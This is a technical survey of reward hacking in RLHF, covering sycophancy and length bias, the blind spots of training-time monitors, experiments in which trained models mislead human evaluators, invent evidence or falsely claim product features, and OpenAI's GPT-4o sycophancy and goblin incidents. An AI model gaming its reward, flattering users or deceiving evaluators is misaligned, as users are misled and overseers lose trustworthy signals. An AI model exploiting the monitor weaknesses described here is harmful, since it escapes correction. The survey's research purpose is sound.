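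*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also questions how much preference data contributes to sycophancy. It found that chosen and rejected answers differed only slightly in sycophancy on average in the data behind three families of open models, which is evidence against a large bias in the labels. But a gap of 0.12 can nearly double the rate of agreement at a pressure of 10, and an average over all prompts can hide a larger gap on the few prompts that state a false belief.

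## What distribution-shift alarms show during training

Suppose a developer runs several monitors while training raises a policy's agreement with false beliefs from 30% to 76%. As before, assume that prompts containing false beliefs make up 5% of the total and that 62% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, which gives a reward gap of about 0.5. These figures are enough to estimate what most of the monitors would show.

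### Novelty scores

A novelty score measures how far an answer is from the answers the base policy usually gives. The developer might set the alarm threshold so that 1% of the base policy's answers exceed it. On false-belief prompts, 30% of the base policy's answers agreed with the user, so these answers helped set the threshold. If agreeing answers exceed it as often as corrections do, the alarm rate stays at 1% however common agreement becomes.

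Even if agreeing answers are slightly unusual, the alarm rate hardly rises. If 1.5% of them exceed the level, compared with 0.8% of corrections, the alarm rate rises from 1.0% to 1.3% on false-belief prompts and from 1.00% to 1.02% across all prompts.

### Disagreement among reward models

Another monitor scores each answer with several reward models and treats a wide spread of scores as a warning. Developers can also subtract the spread from the reward, so the policy gains less from answers the models disagree on. Both uses depend on the models making different mistakes.

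Reward models trained on the same biased labels make the same mistake on false-belief prompts, because the labels imply the same reward gap in favor of agreeing answers. Suppose this gap averages 0.5 across the models with a standard deviation of 0.05, and all of that spread comes from the rewards for agreeing answers. Subtracting the standard deviation from those rewards leaves a gap of 0.45, and the policy agrees 72% of the time instead of 76%.

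*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models on human preference data. The researchers pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had almost the same accuracy on held-out labels. On Reddit summaries, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when choosing the best of 16 summaries, two of these models with different pretraining picked the same one only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two that shared their pretraining.

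This variety made ensembles useful. With best-of-64 on the same task, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90.0% for one with separate pretraining. Ratings from a second judge, Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, also favored the ensembles but revealed more reward hacking during reinforcement learning than the first judge's ratings did.

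The ensembles did not stop every exploit. In dialogue, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data were lists, but training against the ensemble raised that share to roughly 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. The ensemble's members all gave higher scores to these changes, so there was little disagreement to detect.

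Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to shared extrapolation, in which the policy moves far from the data and all the reward models err in the same direction there. That fits the summaries, which became much longer than those in the data. The lists may have a simpler explanation, since about 8% of answers in the data were already lists. If the policy also started at 8%, reaching 50% multiplies the odds by 11.5. At that run's penalty strength of 0.05, a reward gap of 0.12 between lists and other answers would be enough. That gap would arise if 53% of raters preferred lists. Lists would then make up 8.4% of preferred answers and 7.6% of rejected ones, both of which round to 8%.

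*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion, but its labels were synthetic, so it did not test ensembles against mistakes that human raters share. Later work mostly made ensembles cheaper to run or combined them differently. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists reward models that share most of their parameters, ensembles of small add-on modules, averages of several models' parameters, and networks that send each input to specialized parts. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) found that ensembles and parameter averaging greatly reduced hacked answers but did not eliminate them. These methods vary the model but leave the raters' shared errors in the labels. An ensemble could reveal the bias toward agreement if some members were trained on labels from raters without it.

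Anyone who uses disagreement between reward models as an alarm also has to put the models' scores on a common scale. The Bradley-Terry model fixes only score differences, so two reward models can agree on every comparison and still differ by a constant. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small penalty that kept each pair's scores centered near zero.

### KL divergence

On false-belief prompts, the change from 30% to 76% has a KL divergence of 0.45 nats, about the same as best-of-3 selection. Averaged over all prompts, this change adds only 0.02 nats. By the usual formula, the best-of-64 selection in Eisenstein and colleagues' study comes to 3.2 nats, and the largest selection by Gao and colleagues, from 60,000 samples, comes to 10 nats. Eisenstein and colleagues report that reinforcement learning reached much higher KL divergences than best-of-N.

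KL divergence also doesn't measure whether a change is good. A policy that stopped agreeing with false beliefs altogether would have a KL divergence of 0.36 nats on these prompts, close to the 0.45 of the policy that got worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the same criticism and gives a sycophantic tone as an example of a change that adds little KL divergence.

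The trend over time is hard to interpret too. Gao and colleagues saw KL divergence rise throughout reinforcement learning, while *A Long Way to Go* reports that it usually fell in the second half of training, after the policy had gained reward. Some developers adjust the KL penalty during training to hold the divergence near a target, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes as common. The measured divergence then mostly reflects the target they chose. The simplest estimate, an average of log probability ratios over sampled answers, is also noisy and can be negative.

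A tight KL budget may not stop a policy from using shortcuts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that, in DPO and similar methods, policies with smaller KL budgets relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

### Reward scores and held-out accuracy

If corrections score 0 and agreeing answers score 0.5, the average reward on false-belief prompts rises from 0.15 to 0.38, but successful training would also raise it. The base policy already gave agreeing answers, so the highest score stays at 0.5 and an alarm for unusually high scores would not go off.

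Accuracy on held-out rater labels does not change if the reward model and the test set stay the same. Fresh labels from the same raters would have the same bias.

The comparisons would also become less informative, because raters who see two agreeing answers cannot show whether they prefer agreement or correction. When the policy agrees 30% of the time, 42% of answer pairs on false-belief prompts contain one agreeing answer and one correction. The share is 36% at 76% agreement and 4% at 98%.

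If the developer asks the same raters to compare the new policy with the old one on these prompts, the new policy wins about 55% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The usual human evaluation would therefore show an improvement. Judges who always preferred the correction would give the new policy a win rate of only 27%.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to track scores and disagreement, and to look for answers with unusually high reward but weak independent validation. An independent validator could catch the false answers if it checked facts and did not share the raters' preference.

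### Counting features

The developer could instead measure how often the policy agrees with the user. On false-belief prompts, about 18 answers from each policy would give an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 76%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Across all prompts, agreement would change by only 2.3 percentage points, and detecting that change from an overall rate of 60% would take about 7,000 answers from each policy.

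This alarm works only for features that someone has decided to track. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* compares tracking individual artifacts to whack-a-mole. Correcting for one feature may not fix the underlying problem. In the study of DPO-like methods, a length correction did not relieve overoptimization and may have made it worse.

A change in frequency can also be an improvement. If the raters had preferred corrections by the same margin, training would have cut agreement from 30% to 5%, and the same alarm would have gone off. The developer knows which direction is better when the user's belief is false, but for many features nobody knows. For example, the shorter summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' third task may have avoided mistakes by leaving out numbers, or they may have left out facts that readers needed.

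### Evidence that hacked answers are outliers

The strongest evidence for novelty alarms comes from *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each prompt and answer into a short list of numbers, typically 128 or 256 of them. Training encourages the model to keep information that predicts the raters' choices and discard the rest.

The alarm compares an answer's numbers, $s$, with those of answers from the model before reinforcement learning, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

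$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

The researchers use the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations. If the original answers are roughly normally distributed, statistical tables give the value that only 1% of them should exceed. The researchers flag answers above that value and track the share they flag.

In tests of four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 15 datasets, answers labeled as hacked lay far from the original answers in every combination, while normal answers from the trained policy stayed close. With a standard reward model, the share of flagged answers was low early in training and then rose sharply. GPT-4's preference for the policy's answers also fell late in training, which is separate evidence of a problem. Stopping training when the share of flagged answers rose produced better policies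 than using a KL penalty.

Held-out accuracy did not provide this warning. For the Llama 2 model, InfoRM scored 73.7% on held-out helpfulness comparisons and the standard reward model scored 73.6%, although the standard one led to much more hacking. The alarm depended on InfoRM's compressed representation, because outliers in the standard reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to hacked answers.

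These results show that a well-designed alarm can detect common exploits across many kinds of prompts. Whether it can detect agreement with false beliefs depends on how the researchers decided which answers counted as hacked.

### How the study labeled hacked answers

The researchers showed GPT-4 a prompt and an answer and asked whether the answer had severe repetition, excessive caution, or extensive deviation from the question. They did not ask about factual errors or sycophancy. The wrong answer about the coat is short, direct and on topic, so GPT-4 should label it normal. If a policy gave many such answers, they would count as evidence that normal answers stay close to the original ones.

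One of the 15 datasets was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, but its labels came from the same three criteria. Researchers could relabel those answers for truth and check whether the false ones were outliers.

Human checks of GPT-4's labels do not show that the definition behind them covered every exploit. For *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, which shares much of the InfoRM study's method, two experts judged 200 dialogue answers and agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of them. But the experts used criteria similar to GPT-4's: departures from the user's intent, redundancy and excessive caution. Their agreement therefore shows only that GPT-4 applied the definition well.

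The researchers found that GPT-4 could not identify hacked summaries precisely, so they labeled InfoRM's outliers as hacked. Using those labels to show that hacked summaries are outliers would be circular. Experts agreed with the labels on 95% of 200 summaries, which is independent support, but the criteria were again wordiness, irrelevance and repetition.

The comparison of overall quality has a similar weakness. The prompt asked GPT-4 for the ranking that most humans would give, so if most humans prefer agreement, a judge that followed the prompt perfectly would prefer it too. Adding factual accuracy to the list of criteria would help only where GPT-4 could recognize errors, and GPT-4 would still miss mistakes it shared with the raters.

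The change in distance is also probably too small to trigger an alarm. Suppose one direction in a 128-number representation encodes agreement with the user, and consider only false-belief prompts. If 30% of answers agree, an agreeing answer lies 1.5 standard deviations from the average in that direction, and a correction lies 0.65 from it. Replacing a correction with an agreeing answer adds about 1.9 to the squared distance, compared with an alarm level of about 168.

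A test of averages could make better use of the same representation. The rise to 76% moves the average in that direction by one standard deviation, a shift that could be detected in a batch of 25 answers to false-belief prompts. Like a feature count, this test would show that the answers had changed but not whether they had improved.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* proposes another alarm, based on how much the total size of the policy's internal activations falls across its last layer. A large drop limits how much information about the prompt can reach the answer, so it may indicate that the policy is ignoring the question and repeating a template. An answer that agrees with the user depends on what the user said, so there is no obvious reason this alarm would detect it.

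Language models can also look for hacks by reading the answers. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines examples from eleven public datasets. On open-ended tasks, models without special training separated hacked from normal answers with scores of 0.817 to 0.962, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The four best models were less accurate on two datasets of longer tasks that involve using tools. As with InfoRM, these scores measure how well a detector matches the existing labels.

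### Gibberish as the clear out-of-distribution case

These alarms can catch exploits like the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found. They used reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty, to train a language model to write answers that a reward model would score highly. Before scoring, they replaced each token (a word or part of a word) with another according to a fixed random scheme. With the reward model that led RewardBench 2, the average score rose from −18.15 to 43.78. GPT-5's answers to the same prompts averaged 17.48, and each of the 800 gibberish answers outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

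Random tokens averaged only −3.42, so being unfamiliar was not enough to earn a high score, and optimization had to find particular patterns. The attack also worked on a second reward model, where 92.9% of the gibberish answers outscored GPT-5's.

A novelty score based on how probable the text is under a normal base policy should flag such answers immediately. An alarm for unusually high rewards would catch them too. A KL penalty would probably outweigh their reward. If a policy always wrote the same 2,048-token text, and the base policy gave each token a one-in-ten chance, the KL divergence would be about 4,700 nats. Even with a weak penalty strength of 0.01, the penalty would be 47, more than the average reward.

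Held-out accuracy gives no warning here either, since the reward model topped a public benchmark. It is unclear how an ensemble would react, because Zhang and colleagues trained a separate attack for each reward model.

### Which exploits each alarm can catch

| Monitor | Agreement with false beliefs | More lists | Repetitive or off-topic answers | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of single answers | No | No | Yes, with a suitable representation | Yes |
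| Disagreement among reward models | No, if they share labels | No | Sometimes | Uncertain |
| KL divergence | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Accuracy on rater labels | No | No | No | No |
| Feature counts | Yes, if tracked | Yes, if tracked | Yes, if tracked | Yes, if tracked |
| Questions with known answers | Yes | No | Only if the answer is wrong or missing | Yes |

The check in the last row is the simplest protection against the false-belief exploit. A developer can keep a fixed set of prompts that state false beliefs, run the policy on them at every checkpoint, and grade the answers against reliable references. The set should stay out of training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a policy can learn to satisfy a monitor once the monitor's output is used in training, so the grades would no longer be an independent check if they were used that way.

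## Experiments that trained models on flawed rewards

Formulas and monitors can suggest how training on a biased reward will affect a policy, but researchers have to test this by training a policy on that reward and judging its answers by a separate standard. The results are easy to misread because a fault in the experimental setup can look the same as a fault in the raters.

### Rewards that mostly measured length

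*A Long Way to Go* traced most of the reward gained in training to longer answers on two of its three datasets. WebGPT contains general questions with human comparisons of answers, and Stack contains technical questions with upvotes as labels. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote the preferred answer under a helpful instruction and the rejected one under an unhelpful instruction. The researchers used PPO to train a policy based on Llama 7B on each dataset.

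To separate the effect of length from that of other features, they sorted answers by length into groups spanning 20 tokens and compared the average reward in each group before and after training. Answers in the same group are similar in length, so length explains almost none of the gain within a group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups, so about 2% of the gain came from features other than length.

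| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, trained on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

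The 2% is rough because few groups on WebGPT contained answers from both before and after training. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the WebGPT answers much shorter, the shares were 15%, 57% and 19%. The Stack policy also had little room to lengthen its answers, since they started close to the length limit.

The researchers then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores content:

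$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For WebGPT, a 78-token answer scores 0.5 and a 156-token answer scores 1, whatever they contain. Policies trained on this length-based reward beat the starting policy about as often as policies trained on the learned reward. With 500 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the experiment found no clear difference between the two rewards.

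Language models imitating human raters decided these wins, and those models may themselves favor long answers. On WebGPT, though, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. A preference for length therefore can't fully explain the wins, and training must have changed something else about the answers. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with description. Without the penalty, the win rate on WebGPT was 53%.

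The preference data favored length only slightly. The longer answer had won 55.7% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. But the reward models had low confidence on most pairs, and their few confident predictions mostly favored the longer answer, including many that were wrong. On Stack, the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting policy, and the simulated raters preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time.

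The study doesn't show that the longer answers were worse, since nobody checked them for accuracy and extra length can add information. It is also unclear how closely they resembled the answers in the preference data, which averaged 169 tokens on WebGPT, 236 on Stack and 45 on RLCD. The trained Stack policy wrote answers close to the Stack average in length, while the RLCD policy's answers were about twice the RLCD average.

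### Wrong answers that people approve

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used tasks with known correct answers and had people judge the results. In the question-answering task, based on the QuALITY dataset, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, based on the APPS dataset, the policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

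The researchers trained question-answering policies using two reward models. One was task-specific and trained on human verdicts about answers and arguments of this kind. The other was general and trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena.

For the programming task, Wen and colleagues used a fixed reward rule that they wrote themselves instead of rewards from raters. A program earned 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. Full correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with human verdicts, so the easy tests imitated hurried raters fairly well. Because the rule was fixed, though, the experiment can't show what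 a reward model trained on programmers' preferences would have done.

For the final evaluation, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Each group judged the answers that the policies before and after training gave to 250 questions, without knowing which policy had written them.

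| Reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that both policies got wrong, about 100 per setting, so each increase has a margin of error of roughly 13 points. All three increases are still larger than chance would easily produce.

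After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, evaluators judged its answers less accurately than chance. Their approval of wrong answers rose by 24 points, but overall approval rose by only 6. If about half of the answers were wrong, approval of correct answers must have fallen by around 12 points. Training therefore seems to have made wrong answers more convincing and also made them harder to tell apart from right ones.

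Before training, the question-answering policy already invented evidence, but it was often irrelevant or contradicted the policy's own answer. After training, the policy gave plausible quotations and statistics and argued consistently for one side. Incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, and some passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds versus 540), so they did not put in less effort.

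As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on the true reward. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong answers increased much less than under the flawed rewards. They took this as a sign that their training code worked and that the flawed rewards had caused the problem.

### Missing text in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, disagreed. They had planned to build on the experiment, but found serious faults in its code:

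- **No passage for the reward models.** Both question-answering reward models scored an answer from the question, the two options and the argument. Without the passage, they had no way to check the argument and could reward only how convincing it sounded.
- **A truncated passage for the policy.** The code cut the passages off at roughly 480 tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to settle the question.
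- **Truncated programming problems.** About a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the input limit, so the policy received only part of them. Its programs also could not exceed 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

The policy's behavior fits this diagnosis. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. A policy that always chooses B is right about half the time, and if it can't find the right answer, it can raise its reward only by writing a better argument.

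The critics then corrected the setup and repeated the training, but only for the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer inputs, and had the policy reason before choosing an answer. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt to mark which quotations appeared in the passage. In the original experiment, accuracy went from about 52% to about 50% during training. With the corrected setup, it rose from 49% to 72%, and the critics found no support for the original claim.

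The critics also ran the new models and prompts with the missing text removed again. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. This result complicates their explanation that the missing text alone caused the reward hacking, because removing the text again should then have brought the hacking back. The change of model or prompts must also have mattered, but the critics did not test those separately.

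They did not repeat the human evaluation either. They tested for reward hacking by checking whether accuracy fell while the proxy reward rose, so they could miss a policy whose accuracy stayed flat while its wrong answers became more persuasive.

In a reply posted alongside the critique, the original team said that the flawed rewards were deliberate. They had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long article, as in earlier research on supervising models with weaker judges. They pointed out that they had never instructed the policy to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly. They also said that truncation is common in popular training software and a real constraint for companies that can't afford long inputs.

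This reply is partly reasonable, since many raters do judge answers without reading the sources. But the critics note that judges in the earlier research had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper never explains the choice. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, so a reader could not have worked out the setup from it. The defense is weakest for the policy's own truncated text, because hurried raters are a reason to weaken the judge but not to hide the answer from the model being judged.

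The finding that people approved more wrong answers after training is still valid, but the bugs undermine the explanation that a standard training process caused this. In question answering, more careful raters would not have fixed the reward, because the reward model never received the text it needed. The bugs weaken the programming result less, since most problem descriptions were complete, but that result depends on the two-test rule.

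Chandna and colleagues agree that, in theory, optimizing for human approval clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. They object that this experiment gives little evidence of how strong the effect is when developers train on annotators' judgments. Later work still builds on the original result. For example, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) calls it the closest earlier finding to its own.

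### False claims by a model that had the facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied models that did receive the necessary information. In its simulated shop, an assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer sees only the prices, while the assistant has a table of features. For the cheapest product, the researchers listed the feature the customer wanted as present, listed it as absent, or gave no information about it. They compared Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

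After training, Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature 67.9% of the time when the table showed that it did not, up from 11.8%. When the table gave no information about the feature, the model made this claim 84.5% of the time, up from 20.9%. The researchers also estimated what the model believed from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that it had mainly become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them.

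Truncated inputs can't explain the false claims about absent features, because the correct information was in the assistant's prompt. The model had also made these claims more than 10% of the time before training, so they were already familiar. The result is therefore closer to an exploit inside the training distribution than the disputed question-answering experiment is.

However, its reward was extreme. The training aimed to satisfy customers before they could find out what the features were, and at that point good news would please them whether or not it was true. Raters who could check the feature table would presumably have penalized many of the false claims.

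### Typical text and the loss of variety

A flawed reward can also change a policy without making any single answer worse. After training on preferences, a language model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same joke five times. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. *Verbalized Sampling*, the 2025 study that blames it partly on raters' liking for typical text, measures how typical an answer is by its probability under a base model. It writes the reward as

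$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. Substituting this into the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them. The exponent on $\pi_0$ is greater than 1 whenever $\alpha$ is positive, so common answers become more common and rare ones rarer. Like preference collapse, this happens even with a perfect reward model.

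To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from the human-rated HelpSteer data. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. An advantage of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 or 1.47, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65. The answers in each pair were matched only on correctness, so the more typical ones may also have been clearer or more complete.

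These estimates need adjusting before they can be used in the formula, because the researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For answers of equal length, the estimate has to be divided by the number of tokens. For example, suppose the base policy tells one 20-token joke ten times as often as another that is equally good and equally long. With $\alpha$ = 0.57 and $\beta$ = 0.1, the uncorrected estimate gives an exponent of 6.7 and makes the common joke about 5 million times as frequent as the other. The corrected exponent is about 1.29, which gives a ratio of about 19. With the weaker penalty of $\beta$ = 0.01, the corrected ratio is about 7,000, so typicality bias could still remove most of the variety under strong optimization.

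The study also followed Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 70B, through its stages of training. It scored variety by how much repeated answers differed in meaning, with 0% for identical answers. The score fell from 22.5% for the base model to 5.3% after DPO. Some of this loss came before DPO, while the model was learning to imitate example answers, so a bias in preference labels can't explain that part. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that training by imitation can reduce or increase variety relative to the target, depending on the model and the data.

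The model could still produce its other answers. *Verbalized Sampling* is named for its method of asking a model for several answers along with their probabilities. With this method, the variety score after DPO was about 15%. The stated probabilities may not be essential, because *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for many answers worked about as well.

Mode collapse moves a policy toward the base policy's most common answers, so an alarm for unusual answers would go off less often as the collapse worsened. Raters who judge one answer at a time would also miss it. Each answer may be as good as before, so whether mode collapse counts as reward hacking depends on whether the developers value variety. An auditor can detect it by sampling the same prompt many times and comparing the answers.

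### Four questions for reading a training experiment

1. **Was the task solvable?** Readers should look for the exact input the policy received, after any truncation. Researchers can give that input to a capable model or a person and count how many questions they can answer. They can also train the policy on the true reward and see whether it improves.
2. **Was the reward realistic?** A reward model should have the information that raters would have. If a simple rule replaces the raters, the researchers should report how well it matches human judgments, both before and after optimization.
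3. **Were the answers typical of the base policy?** The most direct evidence is how often the behavior occurred before training. An average length or a KL divergence is a weaker substitute.
4. **Who judged the result?** The final standard should come from known answers or from judges who do not share the suspected bias.

| Experiment | Task solvable? | Basis of the reward | Behavior before training | Final standard |
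|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Long Way to Go* | Yes, but open-ended | Human choices, upvotes or generated labels | Shorter answers | Simulated raters |
| Wen and colleagues, questions | Usually not | Arguments without the passage | Invented evidence, less convincingly | Known answers and timed evaluators |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | For about two-thirds of problems, at most | Two easy tests | Clearer programs that failed simple tests | Full tests and timed evaluators |
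| Chandna and colleagues, corrected questions | Yes | Arguments with the passage | Accuracy near chance | Known answers only |
| Liang and colleagues | Yes, if the table listed the feature | Immediate user satisfaction | False claims in 12% of cases where the feature was absent | Feature table, with a model classifying the claims |

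## Two cases from ChatGPT

OpenAI has published accounts of two exploits that reached ChatGPT's users. In April 2025, an update made the chatbot flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. From late 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often. Both habits appeared in fluent, ordinary-looking answers, and OpenAI's usual checks did not prevent the models' release.

### A new reward from user feedback

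OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, the model in the first case. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate good answers, then used reinforcement learning with several rewards at once. The rewards measured whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior.

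The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made the problem worse, because it sometimes favors agreeable answers.

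A hypothetical example shows how harmless-looking changes can combine this way. Suppose the primary reward scores agreement with a false belief 0.4 lower than a correction, while user feedback scores agreement 0.5 higher. The base policy agrees 30% of the time, and the optimization pressure is 10.

| Weight on user feedback | Combined reward gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.22 | 5% |
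| 35% | −0.085 | 15% |
| 50% | +0.05 | 41% |

If two changes each add 15 percentage points to the weight on feedback, either one alone leaves the policy agreeing less often than it did before training, but both together make it agree more often. OpenAI has not published its actual reward weights.

Thumbs ratings also differ from the comparisons that paid raters make. The person who clicks has usually written the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias toward agreement to be largest in that case. That person also sees only one answer, so a user who believes the coat costs 60 dollars and is told that this is exactly right has no correction to compare it with. Still, OpenAI says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

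The updated model went beyond flattery. OpenAI says it also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### Which checks shared the bias

Before the launch, OpenAI put the model through its standard review.

| Check | Basis of the judgment | Result | Could it expose sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good | Not with these tests |
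| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | No problem reported | Not directly |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage from a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model | No, because it shared the bias |
| Expert testers | Experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec | Some felt the behavior was slightly off | Yes |

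An A/B test gives two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. This one used new users but relied on the same kind of judgment as the new reward. Successful training should have raised thumbs-up ratings whether or not the answers improved, so the good result was weak evidence of quality. The offline evaluations failed because OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discourages it and the company had discussed the risk for some time.

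The expert testers judged the answers against what the model was supposed to do, so their judgments did not depend on users' approval. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a later New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone called the update too sycophantic, and that managers approved it anyway because users in the A/B test returned more often. If so, the team had already identified the exploit, and the failure was that managers gave its finding too little weight.

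The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation, in which it attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

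Users therefore helped to expose a problem that their ratings had helped to cause. A rating records whether someone liked one answer at that moment, but after several days of constant praise, people could see a pattern and complain about it.

### The goblins

The second case developed slowly. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar with them, and the company began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

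The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. This time it found that the mentions clustered in conversations where users had selected a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On those figures, goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

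The clustering did not prove that training was responsible. A request for playful language could produce some mentions of goblins by itself, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask about different things. OpenAI therefore looked at the rewards.

### How the paired comparison found the cause

During reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to the same task. With help from Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI compared how the reward signals scored answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and answers to the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined.

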